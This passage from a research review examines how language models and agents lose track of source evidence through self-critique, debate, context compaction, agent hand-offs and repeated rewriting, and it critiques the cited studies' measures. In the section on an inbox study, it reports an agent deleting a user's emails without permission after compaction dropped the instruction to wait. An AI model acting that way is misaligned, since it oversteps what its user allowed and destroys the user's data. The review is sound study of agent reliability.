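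The training data helps explain this result. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write each simplified question and kept it only if a second model could reach the original answer from it. This selected for rewritings that kept the information needed to reach the answer, making them sufficient statistics in the earlier sense. A school mathematics problem often has such a rewriting because its answer depends on a few numbers. Writing one for a long report is harder when nobody knows what the next question will be. The experiments also measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning remained faithful to the source.

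#### Does longer reasoning lose more?

Shin extends the argument to models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write long chains of thought before they answer. Shin argues that the data processing inequality applies again at each further step, so longer reasoning adds compression without adding grounding in the evidence.

A chain of thought with its source in context doesn't fit the argument, because each new token joins the reasoning text without replacing any of it. The text as a whole can therefore gain information about the source but can't lose any. Long reasoning of this kind falls under Theorem 2, which Shin presents as the remedy.

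This doesn't guarantee good reasoning. A long chain may add claims that the source doesn't support, and its last paragraph may contain less of the evidence than its first. The model may also attend less to a source many thousands of tokens back. The theorem doesn't predict these failures, so showing that they occur requires separate evidence.

Shin's main experiments do not test the claim because they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which reasons in this extended way. Shin does cite studies that found unfaithful chains of thought in 0.04% to 13% of cases across seven models. But Shin describes this kind of research as testing whether a chain of thought explains the model's answer, which is different from testing whether the source supports that answer.

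The claim becomes more plausible when reasoning outgrows the context window and the software has to remove some of the text. Whether the source is lost then depends on which text the software removes, and this kind of removal can also affect a short chain.

### When an agent's software removes the source

Many current agents come closest to a closed loop during compaction, when a summary replaces the earlier conversation. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long tasks rather than a last resort. Afterward, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, the agent sends only the compacted context to the model, so anything the summary left out no longer reaches the model.

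*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compaction procedure. When the conversation nears a limit, typically 90% to 95% of the context window, the software asks the model to summarise its work. It then starts a fresh context with the summary, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a request to continue. A task statement in the user's first message survives only if the summary repeats it or the software is designed to keep it.

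Salle and colleagues tested what compaction removes with OpenCode, an open-source programming agent. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it could run but not read. The first message set three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

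The agents' scores changed much less. Compacting at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of a million tokens. A low limit did hurt GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research. It scored 0.38 with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

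Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to where the information is stored. The agent's programs and results are on disk, where it can reopen them, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A compacted agent is therefore open with respect to its files but closed with respect to what the user told it. The evidence on rules is fairly narrow, since it comes from two programs with two runs per setting, and another language model judged which rules were missing. But in records of real programming sessions, summaries similarly dropped instructions about how to work about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

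An agent that can return to the source won't necessarily do so. In another test, the software saved the full conversation to a file before each compaction and gave the agent its location. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Removing text doesn't always hurt, either. Some agents clear old tool results but keep the tool's name and the request, so the agent can see what it looked up and run the search again. Salle and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that clearing tool results improved performance on an internal search evaluation by 29%. But discarding the model's own earlier reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench from 0.59 to 0.43, though it did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

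#### An instruction lost from an inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, studied how losing an instruction affects an agent's actions. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. This instruction is part of the task statement, and so part of the source evidence. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message that merely told it to carry on, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

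The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions that had lost it (37%) and in two of the 25 that had kept it (8%). When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the agent still sometimes acted against an instruction that was in its prompt. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the message telling the agent to continue, so they are not independent trials.

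In a wider test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and used several methods to compact the conversations. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini preserved 6.7% to 98%, depending on the type of conversation. For one set of agent transcripts, retention reached about 90% for 10,000-token inputs and fell as the inputs grew towards 100,000 tokens. The summaries stayed about the same length, so longer conversations left less room for each detail.

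#### Hand-offs between agents

An agent can also lose the source when it receives only another agent's message about it. Suppose one agent reads the report on the waterworks pump and tells a second only that the cause is a worn bearing. The second agent must write to the manager without the nine days of vibration readings, unless it can open the report or ask the first agent.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the data processing inequality to this case. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the message, which depends only on C. Then

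I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

They conclude that a single agent with the full context, C, can do at least as well as a second agent working from the message. Unlike Shin's account of Reflexion, this argument matches the structure of the system, because the second agent doesn't see C.

The guarantee assumes that the single agent can make full use of its context. *PACE* (2026) says the bound holds in practice only if both designs get the same number of reasoning tokens and the single agent's reasoning does not get worse as its context grows. Separate agents can do better when a task needs divided contexts or outside tools running in parallel. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that Tran and Kiela themselves found the result reversed, with the group of agents doing better, when they hid or replaced much of the context. A short message can be more useful than a damaged or unmanageable context, even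 though it contains no more information.

An agent can make mistakes after a hand-off even when the message left nothing out. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) compares agents that receive messages with agents that receive everything, to separate information lost in messages from failures to select and use what arrived. In its artificial tasks, one compact message could work as well as an exchange of questions and replies, but models sometimes struggled to use complete messages.

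## What has been measured in loops that leave the source out?

Testing whether a closed loop loses evidence requires keeping the source out of later prompts and then comparing the output with that source. Five studies do at least part of this. Shin had a model judge scientific claims through debate, self-questioning and rereading. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, had three small models rewrite their own answers.

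The other three studies pass a text through many rounds of processing without self-critique. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) mainly used translation. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) had models paraphrase, imitate or continue a text. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) had models edit working documents 20 times.

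| Study | What the next step reads | What the study measures | Does this measure the link to the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | Depends on the condition; the paper prints no prompts | How well the evidence supports each claim | Yes, but nobody has validated the score |
| DeVilling | Last answer, instruction to improve it | Change from one draft to the next | No |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Last translation or paraphrase | Share of claims that the original supports | Yes, except for omissions |
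| Perez and colleagues | Last text, same instruction | Toxicity, positivity, difficulty, length | Only for these four properties |
| Laban and colleagues | Current document, next instruction, some irrelevant documents | Similarity to the original after each edit and its reversal | Yes |

### How Shin scores support

The Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) is the average support for the claims in a text. GPT-4o first splits the text into separately checkable claims, breaking up compound statements and leaving out remarks about the method of reasoning. Two smaller models then compare each claim with every passage of the evidence. One measures how similar they are in meaning, and the other tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. A claim that no passage entails counts as zero.

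Suppose an answer about the waterworks pump makes four claims. The report entails three of them, with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and does not entail the fourth. The score is 2.1/4, or about 0.53, although the report supports three-quarters of the claims. A score of 0.349 therefore doesn't mean that the evidence supports 35% of what the model wrote. Rewording can also change the score, because a loose paraphrase can be less similar to the passage than a close one, even if both are accurate.

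Splitting compound statements into separate claims leaves a serious gap in a measure of reasoning, because it doesn't check how the claims are connected. For example, "The pump stopped because the crew lubricated the bearing on schedule" becomes two claims, that the pump stopped and that the crew lubricated the bearing. The report supports both, so the measure doesn't penalize the absurd "because".

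### Debate, voting and a single pass

Shin ran GPT-4o on 300 claims from SciFact, a benchmark that pairs scientific claims with abstracts of biomedical papers. There were 16 conditions, each with a different procedure for reaching a verdict. These are the results for 11 of them:

| Condition | Accuracy | SFS |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 58.8% | 0.349 |
| Single pass with retrieval | 48.1% | 0.301 |
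| Socratic chain of thought | 54.1% | 0.221 |
| Debate | 48.1% | 0.213 |
| Debate with retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 |
| Debate with conformity vote | 51.7% | 0.200 |
| Debate reduced to a majority vote | 53.6% | 0.006 |
| Self-refinement of the weakest step | 21.1% | 0.333 |
| Closed Socratic questioning | 35.3% | 0.308 |
| Rereading protocol | 48.2% | 0.343 |
| Rereading protocol with misleading evidence added | 48.3% | 0.324 |

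The debate with a conformity vote is Shin's main example of the Debate Trap, because it kept 88% of the single pass's accuracy but lost 43% of its score. The majority vote's score fell much further, to 0.006, but its output is only a verdict of about 30 characters, which leaves almost nothing to score. That figure therefore doesn't measure how well the agents argued before they voted.

Other rows are hard to explain by closed loops alone. The Socratic chain of thought involved no debate, yet scored almost as low as the debates. Retrieval, which brings in outside text, was associated with lower scores for both the single pass and debate. The score may depend a good deal on the style of the text, since a page of questions and arguments contains fewer plain statements that match an abstract.

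The paper also does not establish which loops were closed. Its main text refers readers to an appendix for the prompts, but the appendix only names the conditions and points to supplementary files, so it is unclear whether the debaters could still see the evidence after the first round. Even the single pass is ambiguous, because the paper calls it "zero-shot" and lists retrieval separately. The single pass probably included the evidence, since its answers cited 62% of the evidence provided, compared with 50% for debate and 61% for the rereading protocol.

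#### Scores that do not add up

Shin also scored the debate round by round. The score fell from 0.156 in the first round to 0.125 in the fourth, then rose to 0.131 in the fifth. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fell from 0.172 to 0.133 by the third round. Shin says these results confirm the theorem that information cannot rise in a closed loop.

But GPT-4o's overall score for the same debate is 0.213, which is higher than its score for any single round. The overall score would be 0.131 if it were based on the last round, and below 0.156 if it were a plain average of the rounds. The paper does not explain the difference. The two sets of scores may come from different claims or from different parts of the transcripts.

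If the scores are comparable, most of the loss came in the first round, before the loop had repeated much. That round scored 0.193 below the single pass, and the next three together lost only another 0.031. The instruction to debate would then explain more of the drop than repeated self-conditioning does.

### The nearest test of rereading

Shin's rereading protocol, Evidence-Grounded Socratic Reasoning (EGSR), has three roles. The Debater reads the claim and the evidence and writes a first argument. The Questioner asks about statements in that argument that seem weakly supported, citing a passage in the evidence. The Checker consults the evidence again to answer.

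The appendix gives more detail. Each round asks one question, retrieves the five most relevant passages and answers from those passages alone, without the original claim or the earlier reasoning. This should keep an early mistake from influencing the check. The process ends after three rounds at most, or sooner if two of three conditions hold: the evidence is sufficient, the verdict is stable, and the model is clearly more confident in one verdict than in the others. (The pseudocode differs. There the Debater answers the questions, and the loop ends once every answer passes an entailment test.)

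Shin compares the rereading protocol with closed Socratic questioning, in which the model questions its own reasoning without new evidence. Shin describes this condition as keeping the closed structure. The rereading protocol scored 0.343 and closed questioning 0.308, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001) that Shin had predicted. Of the paper's comparisons, this one comes closest to testing whether a self-critique loop does better when it rereads its source.

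The result favours rereading, but neither loop beat the single pass, which scored 0.349. At best, rereading avoided a loss caused by adding self-questioning. The protocol was also 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the single pass and no more accurate than debate.

The two loops differed in more than rereading. EGSR retrieved passages from the SciFact collection while it ran, and its Checker tested statements for entailment, much as the score does. A procedure that removes statements failing such a test should almost automatically score well. In the results section, Shin attributes the gap to the missing evidence, but an appendix attributes it to the style of questioning. The experiment can't separate these causes. Because 90% of EGSR runs ended after one round, the experiment also hardly tests repeated rereading.

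When a single model worked on its own answer, accuracy fell much more than measured support (SFS), roughly the opposite of the Debate Trap. Closed questioning kept 88% of the single pass's SFS but only 60% of its accuracy, and self-refinement of the weakest step kept 95% of the SFS but only 36% of the accuracy.

### How far can the score be trusted?

Shin planned to check SFS against human ratings of faithfulness on a five-point scale. Ten raters in a Korean group each judged 30 items from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark based on Wikipedia, and three raters in an English group each judged 200 SciFact items.

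The raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was at most 0.018. In the English group, pairs of ratings matched 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.7% expected by chance. When asked a simpler question, whether the text contained an unsupported claim, one Korean-group rater answered yes for every item and another for 5%. The English group agreed more here, with pairwise kappas of 0.15 to 0.58.

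Two people rated both sets, and their average ratings moved by 0.8 and 1.4 points in opposite directions. Shin takes this as evidence that human judgement is unstable. But the sets differed in language, subject and items, so some of the shift may reflect real differences between the texts.

Because of the disagreement, Shin did not compute the planned correlation between SFS and human ratings. That was reasonable, but it leaves the score without human validation. In a small follow-up on 15 items, language models flagged an average of six as unfaithful, while the human raters flagged none. The follow-up classed the items as unfaithful because the theorem predicted they would be, so it can't show that the models were right.

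Shin argues that SFS is more stable than the human ratings because the conditions ranked in the same order when Claude, rather than GPT-4o, split the texts into claims. But that check covered only three conditions, and two random orderings of three items match one time in six.

The ranking reversed under FActScore, which also splits a text into claims but scores their factual accuracy. Debate scored 0.59 and the single pass 0.32. Shin attributes this to debaters writing true sentences that the supplied evidence doesn't support. This is possible, and it would be a failure of faithfulness to the source. The case against debate therefore depends on which measure is used.

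The repetition on 1,000 FEVER claims adds less evidence than its size suggests. The rereading protocol used evidence the model had generated itself, with no outside source, and Shin says this was not a full replication. Debate again scored lower than the single pass, but the difference was 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 1.12 on SciFact. A gap that small is statistically detectable with 1,000 claims but has little practical importance.

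Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. Another debate method, UDPO, scores 0.207 in the main table but approximately zero in a figure caption. The paper gives a confidence interval of −0.222 to −0.193 for the collapse under majority voting, but this interval excludes the difference from the single pass, −0.343. It would fit the difference between voting and ordinary debate, −0.207.

### Drafts that stop changing

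DeVilling ran 144 ten-round sequences with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. In every round, the model received its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. In half the sequences, the third round included one outside check, such as a calculation.

The main measure was normalised edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one draft into the next, divided by the length of the text. Without the outside check, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 37% for Gemini, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 84% for Claude. With the check, the distance rose from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

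DeVilling describes the decline as a loss of "informational change" and concludes that closed reflection tends towards stasis. The data show that drafts became more alike, but not that evidence disappeared, because edit distance was measured between consecutive drafts and never against the source.

In the sentence "Vibration rose for nine days before the pump stopped," changing "nine" to "five" replaces two of the 53 characters, an edit distance of about 0.04, but makes the finding false. Moving "for nine days" to the front gives a much larger distance without losing any information. An exact copy has a distance of zero and also loses nothing. If anything, a falling distance suggests that later rounds have less opportunity to lose evidence. The loop may have settled on a faithful answer, or on one that dropped the vibration readings in the first round.

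The rebound is equally hard to interpret. New material in the prompt, correct or not, gives the model something to rewrite, so a false calculator result could also have increased the distance. The instruction not to add information probably also made the drafts converge faster. Even so, only 9 of the 24 GPT-4o-mini sequences without a check levelled off by DeVilling's own criterion.

The study's other measures have the same limitation. They track new word sequences, changes in meaning between drafts, and how evenly the text uses different characters. Accuracy would be more informative, and DeVilling reports that it stayed level or fell slightly in arithmetic and coding without outside checks, but gives no figures. That finding agrees with the weak results of unaided revision in other studies, but it concerns accuracy rather than the link to a source.

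### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed and colleagues had a model translate an English text into another language and back, then repeat the process on its own output without being given the original again. They tested small Llama and Mistral models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles.

One chain began with a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because a rock fell off it. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that also caused an explosion. Each version is fluent, and a reader who hadn't seen the original would have no reason to doubt most of it.

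Mohamed and colleagues measured the drift using FActScore, with the original text as the reference. The score was the share of claims in the latest version that the original supported, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This measures faithfulness to the source but doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that reduced a story to one true sentence would get a perfect score.

These are the average changes in that score for news articles:

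| Model | Via French | Via German | Via Chinese | Via Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.011 | −0.018 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.007 | −0.011 | −0.024 | −0.038 |

The figures can't be average losses per round over the whole chain, since a hundred losses of 0.038 would exceed the entire scale, but they are still useful for comparison. Facts disappeared four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, probably because the models were trained on less Thai.

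Claims lost more support in longer chains. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German with a random choice of model at each step, only 5.4% of claims still had support after ten rounds, or 50 translations. This fell to 4% by the hundredth round, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten. Mixing models did not generally prevent the loss, since a Llama and Mistral pair did worse than Llama alone through both French and Thai.

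The loss also appeared when models rephrased English text, a task closer to revising an answer. In that test on 30 news articles, factuality fell more steadily and was still falling after a hundred rounds, even though the prompt asked the model to preserve the full meaning.

#### What reduced the distortion

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. When Llama translated through French at a temperature near zero, factuality dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A stricter prompt, with instructions not to add, omit or modify any detail, also preserved more of the facts.

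The low-temperature result from Mohamed and colleagues suggests a more limited conclusion than their claim that distortion is unavoidable. Once a loop reaches a stable wording, it stops losing information, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. The stable version may still contain errors from the first two rounds.

### Where drifting texts end up

Perez and colleagues ran chains of 50 steps with six models, starting from 20 texts of different kinds. They measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but not facts. Their method still offers a simple way to test how much of a source survives. For each property, they fitted a line that predicts its value at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

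final value = I + s × initial value,

where I is a constant and s is the slope. A slope of 1 means that differences between the original texts persist. A slope of 0 means that all texts end up at about the same value, wherever they began. With a slope of 0.2, two texts whose difficulty initially differed by ten years of schooling would end up two years apart.

Perez and colleagues use "attractor" for the value towards which texts drift, and define its strength as one minus the slope. Attraction was weakest when models rephrased a text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractor, since texts quickly became inoffensive however toxic they were at the start. In the one small Llama model tested at different temperatures, higher temperature strengthened attraction in the two more constrained tasks, rephrasing and taking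 inspiration.

An angry letter may become polite without losing any facts, so these results are not evidence of factual loss. They do suggest that as the original's influence fades, the model's habits replace lost detail and determine more of the text. An open-ended instruction speeds this up. A critique prompt to "improve" an answer leaves more room for such drift than a prompt to make specific corrections.

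Early behaviour was a poor guide to later behaviour. When the models wrote new texts inspired by an earlier one, Mistral's were less toxic than the small Llama model's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

### Twenty edits to a document

Laban and colleagues tested newer and much stronger models. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, accounts, subtitles and sheet music. The model receives a real document of a few thousand tokens and is told to transform it. In a fresh session, it then receives its own result and is told to reverse the transformation. For example, it splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them in date order. A perfect model would recover the original every time.

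Ten such pairs make 20 edits. After the first edit, the original is no longer in the prompt. The researchers score the result by breaking it and the original into parts, which for a recipe are the ingredients, steps and tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it sharply. This method avoids the main weakness of edit distance and detects omissions as well as errors.

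| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost about a quarter of the content, and all 19 models lost about half. The errors were infrequent but severe, and the models did not flag them. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed the difference.

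The loss slowed as the chain went on. If every pair of edits had lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by the same proportion as the first pair, its final score would have been about 55 instead of 73. Fragile details may disappear first, leaving sturdier ones. The benchmark also repeats its editing tasks within a chain, and repeating a task may do less new damage.

The amount lost depended heavily on the kind of document. For Python programs, 17 of the 19 models kept essentially everything through all 20 edits. But across the 52 fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met the study's 98% standard in only 11. Larger documents, longer chains and irrelevant documents in the prompt all increased the loss.

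These rates don't apply directly to self-critique. The tasks force a model to reorganise the whole document, whereas a model revising its answer can leave most sentences unchanged. The experiment also had no condition in which the model reread the original, and could hardly have had one, since the original was the correct answer to every second task. It therefore shows that strong models lose source content in a closed loop, but doesn't measure how much of that content rereading would save.

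Laban and colleagues compared their scores with general-purpose measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and found that these measures explained at most 25% of the variation in those scores. Using a language model to judge whether two documents match can therefore miss much of the damage, which is a reason for caution about studies that score other loops this way.

The four models tested with tools for reading files, writing files and running code lost an average of six points more than they did without tools, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The set-up was basic, and the models mostly rewrote whole files instead of making targeted changes with code.

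## Can a model stop using a source that is still in its prompt?

When the source stays in the prompt, the model can reread it at every step, so the data processing inequality doesn't force any loss of information about it. The model may still make little use of the source, or follow its own earlier text where the two disagree. The most informative experiments change either the model's earlier answers or the source, then record what the model writes next.

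### A running total with mistakes in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one or more words from the dictionary, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. In the paper's example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the first answer is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

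The researchers scored each update separately. If the model had wrongly answered 60 at the first turn, −36 would count as a correct update at the second, so an early mistake doesn't automatically lower the later scores.

With one word per turn, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were nearly perfect at the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The accuracy of single updates also fell as the turns went on. A constant error rate can't explain that decline, though it could explain the low rate of error-free runs, since 95% accuracy on each of the 14 turns after the first would give 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49.

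Either the longer prompt or the model's growing record of mistakes could be responsible. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length did some damage. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, although the dictionary was the same throughout. The paper calls this the self-conditioning effect. (That is narrower than self-conditioning in general, which doesn't require any mistakes.)

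Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they too got worse as errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

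Because the researchers chose the errors, this is good causal evidence that the content of the history matters. What goes wrong within a turn is less clear. The model might look up the wrong number, or look up the right one and add it incorrectly, and only the first would be neglect of the source. When tested on each step separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. They had more trouble keeping a running total, even when the prompt gave them the numbers directly.

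#### Why thinking helped

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write a long chain of thought before each answer, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the prompt was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the chains of thought and found they did not refer back to earlier answers. If so, the models must have recalculated the total from the word list and the dictionary, in effect rereading the source evidence.

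The paper gives two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The software also deleted the chain of thought from each finished turn, so the model started each turn without its earlier reasoning.

Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still did worse when their history contained errors. The researchers saw this in Gemma3 models, even when they wrote chains of thought to match the wrong answers. This test is harder to interpret because an artificial chain can contain a lookup error or an addition error, and the model may react differently to each.

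Reasoning models could also keep using a text source throughout a very long answer. When Sinha and colleagues supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 gave the right total at least 80% of the time with up to 2,176 words, and Claude 4 Sonnet did so with up to 432. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six.

#### Shorter histories and requests to check

Removing old mistakes from the prompt can also limit their influence. Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns, and it performed better when it saw fewer of them. The method suits this task because the next total depends only on the previous total, the new words and the dictionary. In most other tasks, an earlier turn may contain something the model needs.

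Asking models to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary had mixed results. Gemma3 models became more accurate in the early turns, but the checks added so much text that the models filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode hardly improved. They often failed at the check and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the long recalculation.

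Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in other researchers' annotated records of failed agents. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. This is much weaker evidence than the running totals because nobody altered these agents' histories. An agent may have repeated a mistake because it still misunderstood the task, without being influenced by the earlier record.

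### A counter that held until new text arrived

Accuracy doesn't always fall as turns accumulate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, on a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model wrote how many it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers. It also had to report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. Its own answers, including mistakes, stayed in the prompt.

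The counter made no errors in 8,000 steps on one machine or in another 8,000 on a second. This qualifies Sinha and colleagues' finding that accuracy declines over many turns. Serval sees no contradiction, because the task in that study required a lookup and a two-digit addition each turn, whereas the counter only had to go up by one. A model could do that by continuing the pattern in its last few lines.

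Recognising duplicates requires the model to use records from much earlier in the prompt, and here errors did rise, from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model was no worse at recognising recent codes, missing 7 of 120 repeats from 5 or 40 steps back in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. Errors rose partly because the second half included 160 repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, and the model missed 28 of them. It also reported new codes as duplicates 39 times in the second half, compared with once in the first. Serval thinks the accumulated codes may have interfered with one another.

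The counter also failed in all 20 runs on both machines when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, although this made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. Giving the model a list of the codes seen so far helped it recognise duplicates, but the counter again failed in all 20 runs. Copying and addition errors did not clearly increase in either case.

#### A planted error

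In another experiment, Serval changed one counter value in the model's history to ten more than the true number. The model continued from the wrong value in all 20 runs and was still ten too high about 20 steps later. All the records were still in the prompt, so in principle it could have recounted them. But this model may be unable to count more than a hundred records without writing anything down, and the task asked it to carry the last value forward. The persistent error therefore shows how strongly the history determined the counter, but it is weak evidence that the model ignored records it could have used.

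When each later message began with a statement of the last valid count, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Over 200 steps with the irrelevant block present, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the statement, in none with it, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length in its place. Giving the right count only once, after the first error, was unreliable. Of 15 runs, five never recovered, four recovered for good, four relapsed, and two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to tell.

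Serval cites *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) for the finding that models do not recover after a wrong turn in a conversation. The counter did recover when each new message supplied the missing fact, so the wording of later turns can make a large difference. But Serval's software always had the true count, and in most conversations nobody has such a reliable record.

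### Losing sight of an image

Researchers can also study neglect in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An image is easy to tell apart from the words the model writes about it, so researchers can remove it, replace it or measure how much weight the model gives it.

In *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) had QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, solve mathematical problems with diagrams. They then cut each chain of thought at one of eight points, deleted the image and had the model finish from its own text. They left out the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the image.

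Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%, but removing it halfway lowered the score only from 43.1 to 40.9. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half, which they call visual forgetting.

The small loss has a more favourable explanation too. By the midpoint the model may have written down the lengths and angles it needed, so that its notes were close to a sufficient statistic for the question. A person who has copied the measurements from a diagram can also put the diagram away. The experiment shows that the model no longer depended much on the image, but not that using it more would have helped. (For the second half of the chain, it also belongs with experiments in which the source is absent.)

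#### What the attention measurements show

When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that sets how much that earlier token contributes. The weights add up to one. Sun and colleagues found that the image's share of attention declined as the reasoning went on, and in several examples it had largely faded after about 20% of the tokens.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, saw the share fall to almost nothing in another model, Vision-R1, though they plotted only one randomly chosen problem. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of video, reports a similar decline for the most important of 128 frames.

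In its review of earlier work, *ReGround* (2026) describes a related measure, the mutual information between the image and each new token, given the text so far. It falls as the text gets longer, which means only that later tokens add less information about the image. The text keeps every earlier token, so no information already written is lost.

Attention is also an imperfect measure of how much a model uses a source. *ReGround* cites evidence that the question's tokens can act as compressed descriptions of the image, so a model that attends to them may be drawing on the image indirectly, even when it pays little attention to the image itself.

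#### When longer reasoning hurts

Accuracy is a more direct test of whether the neglect does harm. Tian and colleagues stopped three reasoning models at various points in their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose with some reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

GPT-5 then classified about 55% of Vision-R1's mistakes as perception errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% as logic errors. The paper reports that stopping the reasoning earlier would have recovered 32.35% of the perception errors. Elsewhere it says a majority of them, which would be right if the 32.35% were a share of all errors. Either figure overstates the damage from long reasoning, because an error counted as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any of several stopping points, and some of those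 answers will have been lucky guesses.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models described things that were not in the picture more often on all five perception benchmarks. As the chains of thought got longer, performance generally rose and then fell, and it peaked earlier on perception tasks than on mathematics. Models also did worse with an empty chain of thought than with one of normal length. These results are evidence against using very long reasoning for simple visual questions, but they don't support a rule that each extra step loses evidence.

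#### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the chain of thought. Attention to the image rose immediately, and final accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with ordinary reasoning. In another version, they inserted only a sentence such as "I have to look back", which also raised attention to the image and reduced the late decline in accuracy, but by less.

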